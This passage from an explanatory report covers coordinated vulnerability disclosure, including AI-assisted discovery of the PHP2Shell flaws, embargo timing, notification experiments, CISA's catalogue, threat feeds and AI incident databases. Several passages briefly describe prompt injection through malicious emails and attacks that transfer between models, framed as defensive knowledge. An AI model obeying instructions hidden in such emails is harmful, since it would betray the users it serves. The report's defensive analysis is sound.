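PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, was a harder test of coordination. It isn't AI software, but researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell. Many competing companies then had to keep the flaws secret.

Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains the underlying mistake. If PHP ran out of memory while building a piece of data, it stopped and left the half-built data behind. Its cleanup code then treated the data as complete, which could let an attacker run code by sending a carefully written web request. PHP's maintainers had known about the problem since 2024, but they didn't consider it urgent and struggled to find a fix that wouldn't break other software.

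The security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July, at the request of the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers at Calif and OpenAI both identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) dates the first report to 1 August.

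Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the problem separately. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early* says that a Wiz researcher asked an AI agent to check whether a WordPress weakness also affected Drupal, another program for building websites. After eight hours, the agent reported that Drupal was not affected but that PHP itself had a flaw.

Two teams therefore found a way to exploit the same long-standing flaw within weeks of each other. Attackers with similar models might have done so too, but the researchers had some of the best models available, and people still had to choose targets and check the results.

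About 15 people from different companies worked on the fix. The PHP Foundation planned to release it on 22 October, but the secret got out first. This timeline combines the Foundation's account in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) with Amazon's observations, quoted by Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
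|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaw on an Amazon decoy server |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE identifiers begin to spread online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that it will release the fix a day early |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first exploit code |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard releases fixed copies of PHP |
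| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

A consultant posted the identifiers to warn other PHP users. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant apologised and explained that a contact had said there was no embargo, meaning no agreement to keep the flaws secret until the release.

The Foundation criticised Chainguard because attackers could study its fixed copies while most users still had no patch. Chainguard's chief executive defended the release, saying he had consulted other researchers and made the fix available to everyone. The first exploit code can't have come from the release, because it appeared more than five hours earlier.

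Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that night. Governments and other organisations took websites offline, including 32 UK government services, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

Very few of these attempts seem to have worked. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. An attacker had to know the exact version and build of PHP to take control of a server. Some break-ins may still be undiscovered.

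Secrecy therefore failed in its last few days, but by then the fix was almost ready. If the researchers had published in August, attackers could have had more than two months to exploit the flaw before a patch was available. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker behind the 17 October attempt had learned about the flaw. It may have been through a leak or another independent discovery.

The fix also couldn't help everyone. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions too old for normal support. The PHP project published limited fixes for some old versions, but many owners depended on their hosting company or Linux distributor to supply a fix.

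### More reports for the same maintainers

The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Its director says the project receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago but doesn't have twice as many developers to review them, according to Root.cz's *PHP Foundation je podfinancovaná, má jen jednoho zaměstnance na plný úvazek*. The proposed changes include ordinary improvements, so the figure doesn't measure security reports.

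In May 2026, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant-funded security team for PHP and the projects built on it. daily.dev's *The PHP Foundation launches an Ecosystem Security Team* describes the team as partly a response to AI-generated vulnerability reports, which put pressure on volunteers, but gives no count of the reports. Daniel says many AI findings are false or concern software that is never exposed to the internet. A maintainer may need hours to establish that, which leaves less time to fix real flaws.

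OpenAI expects similar findings "to increase sharply in the coming months", Mother Jones reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the slow, manual process used for PHP would not be enough, and suggested that governments might have to repair other people's servers.

More staff would help, but PHP's delay also came from how the team made decisions. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* says the security team repeatedly got stuck trying to reach consensus on the 2024 problem. The team now plans to allow majority decisions and involve the Foundation's leaders earlier in difficult cases.

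### Should the 90-day period change?

Some maintainers doubt that AI-found flaws are still worth keeping secret. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw reported with a language model's help, and to stop handling such reports under embargo. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and several internet address servers seemed to agree.

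ROI AI, a company that reports AI-found flaws, objected that publishing them would help attackers and put maintainers under more time pressure. It argued that language models could help sort the reports, and that several people reporting the same flaw would be a useful sign of urgency. Companies involved in the PHP response also defended embargoes. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* warns that even a firewall rule can reveal a secret flaw, because attackers can test which requests it blocks. Fastly sells firewall protection and was criticizing another supplier that had acted earlier.

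A shorter deadline would be a compromise. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 10,000 servers, attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding the secret flaw, and the supplier needs 70 days to fix it, about as long as PHP took. Attackers then have a 50% chance of finding it before the fix. A 30-day deadline cuts this to 26%, but everyone learns about the flaw on day 30. As before, attackers compromise 1% of the remaining servers each day after publication, and owners patch at once. The expected number of compromised servers, to the nearest hundred, is:

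| Daily compromises if attackers find the secret flaw | Private until the fix on day 70 | Published on day 30, fixed on day 40 | Published on day 30, fixed on day 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of remaining servers | 400 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| 1% of remaining servers | 1,600 | 1,300 | 3,600 |

The shorter deadline is better only if attackers would exploit the flaw widely while it is still secret and publication makes the supplier fix it much faster. Neither seems to have been true of PHP, where the fix required major changes and nobody has reported widespread attacks before October. A missing login check might take an afternoon to repair, so a deadline of a week or two would carry much less risk. This is an argument for basing the deadline on how difficult the repair is rather than on whether AI found the flaw.

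### What AI framework developers can expect

Makers of AI frameworks often resemble the PHP Foundation more than Microsoft. They may have few people to check reports, and their users install fixes themselves. The finding that Glasswing firms kept up with outside reports is therefore weak evidence about whether the makers of a small framework could do the same.

Writing a framework in Python doesn't protect it from the new tools either. At the Glasswing firms, reports of missing permission checks and similar mistakes grew about as much as reports of flaws that a machine can easily confirm. Attackers have exploited such mistakes in Langflow and LiteLLM. Some of the outside researchers who moved away from the Glasswing firms' code may also turn to AI frameworks.

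A small team could ask for a working test and a proposed patch with each report, which would make false reports easier to reject and real flaws quicker to fix. Companies that depend on a framework could provide staff or money to help check reports and fix flaws. Early access to a strong model would help the team look for flaws itself, but without enough people to fix them, the team would mostly add to its list of unfixed vulnerabilities.

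The team must also decide who receives a patch before its release. Hosting companies can protect many users at once if they have time to prepare, but every extra recipient could leak the flaw or release the fix early, as Chainguard did. PHP's experience suggests stating the embargo and the exact release time in every message, including any that recipients might forward, and having a fix ready to publish at short notice.

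## Does sharing security knowledge reduce exploitation?

Publishing a flaw doesn't protect a server whose owner never hears about it. Companies, governments and researchers therefore share security information in several ways. Suppose that customers install the hypothetical email assistant on their own servers, and criminals start exploiting its path traversal flaw:

| What people share | Example | Furthest effect measured in the studies described here |
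|---|---|---|
| Direct warnings | An email telling a customer that its server has the flaw | More repairs, in controlled experiments |
| Lists of flaws under attack | An entry in CISA's known-exploited catalogue | Faster repairs, but without a controlled comparison |
| Indicators of attack | The internet address that the criminals are using | How much different lists overlap, and how late they are |
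| Catalogues of techniques and incidents | An account of how attackers hide instructions in email | How organisations collect and pass on reports |

For any of these to prevent an attack, the information has to reach the owner, who has to read it, believe it and repair the flaw completely before an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. None of the studies tracks all of these steps through to a prevented attack.

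### The Heartbleed experiment

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including its secret keys. On 24 April 2014, 17 days after its disclosure, researchers scanned the public internet and found almost 590,000 vulnerable machines. They excluded devices that owners probably couldn't patch and machines registered to two organisations that didn't manage them. This left 212,805 machines and 4,648 email contacts.

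The researchers warned a random half of the contacts on 28 April and the rest nine days later. After one day, 20.6% of the first group had started patching, compared with 10.8% of the second group, which had not yet been warned. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The second group caught up after it was warned, and both levelled off at about 57%. The experiment is good evidence that warnings lead owners to patch sooner. It can't show how many owners would never have patched without a warning, because everyone eventually received one.

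These figures also overstate patching, because a contact counted as having patched after repairing a single machine. An attacker who had already copied a server's secret key could keep using it after the patch, until the owner replaced the key and cancelled the old certificate, the file used to confirm that the key belongs to the server. Among popular websites still vulnerable two days after disclosure, only 10.1% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those that did kept the same key. For many owners the warning came late, because attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaw within a day of its disclosure.

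### Larger experiments in 2016

*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested whom to warn about security problems and what to tell them. The study covered industrial control systems exposed to the internet, firewalls with gaps in their rules for newer internet addresses (IPv6), and servers that attackers could use to flood other people's networks with traffic. These problems affected about 310,000 machines in total.

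Detailed emails sent directly to network operators worked best. After two weeks, three times as many of these operators had repaired at least one control system as in a group that received nothing. For the firewall problem the ratio was 2.4, but the baseline was the weeks before the emails, because the researchers felt obliged to warn everyone.

The best emails got at most 18% of operators to repair anything. Most of the effect came within a few days, and a second email a month later didn't help. Emails translated into German or Dutch seemed less effective, perhaps because some recipients mistook a translated email from an American university for a scam.

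Warnings had no clear effect on the servers used for flooding attacks. The team thought this was because the servers' operators had already ignored earlier campaigns. Another reason may be that these servers mainly harm people other than their operators.

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, divided 44,790 vulnerable websites into five equal groups. Starting in January 2016, they warned four groups through different channels and did not warn the fifth. Most of the sites used old versions of WordPress with known flaws. The other 925 were popular sites with flaws that their owners probably didn't know about.

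| Type of site | Number of sites | Fixed after about a month, warned groups | Fixed after about a month, unwarned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress sites with known flaws | 43,865 | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Popular sites with previously unknown flaws | 925 | 12.6% | 2.2% |

Warnings added little for WordPress because many owners were installing updates anyway. They helped much more where no update existed and the owner had no other way to learn about the flaw. Chance slightly inflated that second result, because nine of the warned sites shared a faulty third-party component and all became safe on the same day. Without those repairs, the repair rate for the warned groups would still be 11.4%.

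The main obstacle was getting anyone to read the reports. Of the 35,832 sent, only 2,064 (5.8%) demonstrably reached someone. Site owners who read a report made the repair about 40% of the time. At those rates, 1,000 reports would reach 58 readers and lead to about 23 repairs. If attackers would have broken into a tenth of the repaired sites, those repairs would prevent two or three break-ins. Finding a better way to reach owners could therefore achieve more than improving the text of the reports.

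### Who should receive the warning?

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, warnings sent through national computer security teams were much less effective than direct emails. Asking the US team to pass warnings on to teams in other countries produced no measurable improvement, possibly because the US team never forwarded them.

*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes later campaigns that had better results. They warned about servers that let strangers change internet address records. The researchers contacted 168 national teams and, to put pressure on them, showed them how their countries compared with others. Over three campaigns, owners fixed 97.96% of the vulnerable domains and 53.59% of the vulnerable servers. These totals include any repairs that would have happened without a warning, so they can't be compared directly with results from the controlled experiments. The specific flaw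 and the comparison between countries may also have suited these teams better.

Contacting whoever can fix the problem also helps. *Make notifications great again* (2017) found that warning the operators of faulty nameservers, which look up internet addresses, worked slightly better than warning the customers whose domains depended on them. Customers had more reason to care but had to persuade the operator to act.

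Cloud companies host many of the exposed Ollama servers, so they are an obvious place to send warnings. But *Behind the Curtain* (2025) found that many web hosting companies don't watch closely for abuse or make customers repair their sites, partly because they believe an attack on one customer won't harm their own systems.

Besides forwarding an email, a provider can quarantine a vulnerable machine by restricting its connection until the owner repairs it. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied this approach. Quarantine gives owners a strong reason to act, but it could also cut off a business that depends on the machine. For an AI server that anyone can take over, a provider could start by blocking outside connections to only the exposed port.

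### Does a place in CISA's catalogue speed up repairs?

CISA's KEV catalogue began in 2021 with *BOD 22-01*, a directive that requires US federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by a deadline. Everyone else can read the list but doesn't have to follow it. SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative* reports CISA's claim that agencies now patch much faster, but CISA is assessing its own programme.

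The most detailed evidence comes from Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used its scans of more than a million organisations. Half of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected were gone after 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. But nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, against 30% of the rest, and owners fix critical flaws sooner whether or not they are on a list. The next comparison separates them by severity:

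| Severity | Speed of repair for listed flaws, compared with unlisted ones |
|---|---|
| Critical | 2.6 times as fast |
| High | 1.8 times as fast |
| Medium | Almost no difference |

Severity therefore explains only part of the gap, and the rest isn't necessarily an effect of the list. CISA adds a flaw only if there is evidence of attacks and a remedy is available, and both could speed up repairs even if CISA published nothing. Bitsight's scans also covered only about a fifth of the catalogue, because they can detect only flaws visible from the internet.

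Federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a listed flaw by its deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Since both groups could read the same list, access to the information alone can't explain the difference. The legal duty probably helped, although agencies may also have had more staff or more help from CISA. Organisations overall fixed only 40% of the listed flaws on time.

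More recent figures are worse. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in a Verizon study fully fixed 26% of the catalogue's critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations also had more listed flaws to fix, so the decline doesn't mean they stopped paying attention to the list. A longer list can be less useful if its readers can fix only a limited number of flaws.

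### How quickly and independently do lists warn people?

A warning also has to come early enough. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in CISA's catalogue had fallen from 8.5 days to 5.0. That is an improvement, but attackers tried to exploit one Langflow flaw within 20 hours. Measuring this delay requires accurate dates, which not every catalogue provides. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one catalogue had dated 11% of its listings to when the flaw became public, which would make those warnings appear instant.

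Several lists of exploited flaws can rely on the same source. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that all but four of the 1,632 exploited flaws it examined in the European Union's vulnerability database came from CISA's catalogue. A company that checked both lists would learn almost nothing extra, and a flaw that CISA missed would probably be missing from both.

### Threat-intelligence feeds

Security companies also sell or give away feeds of indicators, such as the internet addresses that attackers use and the digital fingerprints of their malware. A customer's firewall can block a listed address automatically, without anyone having to read an email, but only if the feed includes the address before the attack.

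*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Vector Guo Li and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malware fingerprints. Most feeds had few entries in common, and larger feeds were not necessarily faster or more accurate.

Bouwman and colleagues (2020), in *A Different Cup of TI?*, found the same problem in expensive commercial feeds. They compared two leading suppliers' indicators for 22 groups of attackers that both suppliers claimed to track. The average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, one supplier listed it about a month after the other.

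A small overlap between two suppliers' lists of indicators can mean that both miss most of what attackers use. If each supplier found indicators independently and at random, and 4% of the first supplier's list also appeared in the second's, then the second had found roughly 4% of all indicators. Real suppliers don't search at random, because they have different customers who may face different attacks. Each could therefore cover its own customers better than this estimate suggests.

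The team also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds. They cared more about saving their analysts' time than about complete coverage. A feed could therefore be worth its price to them even if it stopped few attacks. Neither study measured how many attacks the feeds prevented.

Indicators probably work less well against prompt injection, because an attacker can reword a malicious email in seconds but has to rent a new server to change an address. A feed could still list the web addresses that receive data stolen through injected instructions.

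### Why companies may share too little

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) used an economic model in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* to show how sharing can reduce companies' own security efforts. Suppose two companies face the same attack. An investigation costs $40,000, and any company that has the results avoids a $50,000 loss. Without sharing, both companies investigate and each gains $10,000. If they agree to share, one investigation is enough, but the company that pays for it still gains only $10,000 while the other gains $50,000. Each company would therefore prefer to wait for the other to investigate, and if both wait, both lose $50,000.

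In the model, sharing can give both companies the same protection for less money, so lower spending isn't bad in itself. The danger is free-riding, where companies take information without contributing any. Gordon and colleagues concluded that sharing arrangements need to give companies some incentive to contribute.

Gal-Or and Ghose were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, because useful information makes a company's own security work more productive. A sharing group can also require members to contribute, or the companies can split the cost of the investigation. Governments can avoid part of the problem by paying for a public list like CISA's, though they still depend on companies to report attacks. All of this is theory, and which model fits best depends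 on whether shared information replaces or improves a company's own work.

AI developers have another reason to keep quiet about flaws, because they could lose customers to a competitor if a report showed that their model is easy to attack. Longpre and colleagues suggest that competitive incentives may stop a developer from sharing information about a flaw that also affects other companies' models.

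### What exists for AI

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the goals and techniques of people who attack AI systems, with case studies. The email assistant's developer could look up indirect prompt injection, read how earlier attacks worked and add similar attacks to its tests. In 2024 MITRE also began collecting incident reports, which it shares with participating organisations after removing details that identify the victim.

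AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, records weaknesses in AI systems, including ones that have not yet harmed anybody. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI has caused harm or nearly done so, many of them from news reports. Longpre and colleagues compared how the three take in reports:

| | MITRE ATLAS | AVID | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Incidents | Vulnerabilities and other hazards | Incidents, vulnerabilities and other hazards |
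| Fields in the form (compulsory) | 53 (15) | 13 to 19 (6) | 19 (7) |
| Allows anonymous reports | No | No | Yes |
| Coordinates with other organisations | Yes | No | No |
| Provides for public disclosure | No | Yes | Yes |

ATLAS's long form could give defenders the details they need, but it takes more effort to fill in. A company that has just been attacked may prefer to share details of the attack with a closed group, although developers outside the group then learn less.

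Sharing reports between organisations is also difficult. Longpre and colleagues found no common machine-readable format for reports that coordinating organisations share, so recipients can't easily combine them or search for patterns. Their form, FLARE-AI, is meant to provide such a format. They also found that AI researchers were less aware than software security experts of established coordinators such as CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE.

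In March 2025, several large AI developers announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Longpre and colleagues noted a lack of evidence that these developers share flaw reports. The developers may exchange only general findings, or they may share flaw reports privately, where outsiders can't see them.

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure. The proposal named the agencies that should take part but set no target for faster repairs or fewer attacks. Other industries already have such centres, but they don't guarantee that a supplier will respond. HiddenLayer tried to reach Chroma through the centre for technology companies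 and reported getting no reply.

The available information about these AI projects describes activity, such as who takes part and what a form asks. Counting entries or members wouldn't show whether a developer had changed a product after reading a report. Testing this would be fairly easy with prompt injection. A developer that receives a report of an attack from another company could measure how often the attack succeeds on its own model before and after a repair. There would often be something to repair, because the Gray Swan competition showed that an attack that beats one company's model can also work on another's. A sharing group could also send reports a few days early to a randomly chosen half of its members and compare how quickly the two halves fixed the problem.

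### Does sharing also help attackers?

Attackers can read public warnings too. The honeypot study from 2002 and 2003 found that releasing a patch for a secret flaw led to more attacks. Attackers who find their own address in a feed can also switch to another. Sharing only within a trusted group reduces this risk, but it leaves out small companies, and a large group can still leak. In the PHP case, the CVE identifiers spread online before the fix was ready.

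The danger depends on what people share. A private email telling an owner that their server is out of date gives attackers very little, since they can scan for the server themselves. An entry in CISA's catalogue may draw other criminals to a flaw, but somebody is already exploiting it. A collection of working attacks on unfixed products is much more dangerous, because one theft would give an attacker all of them.

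A sharing group could therefore give everyone the information they need to protect themselves, and restrict access to the rest. If the email assistant had a flaw, customers would need to know which versions were affected and which permission to switch off. The exact wording of the malicious email could go only to the developer, its model supplier and other companies that need to test their own products.
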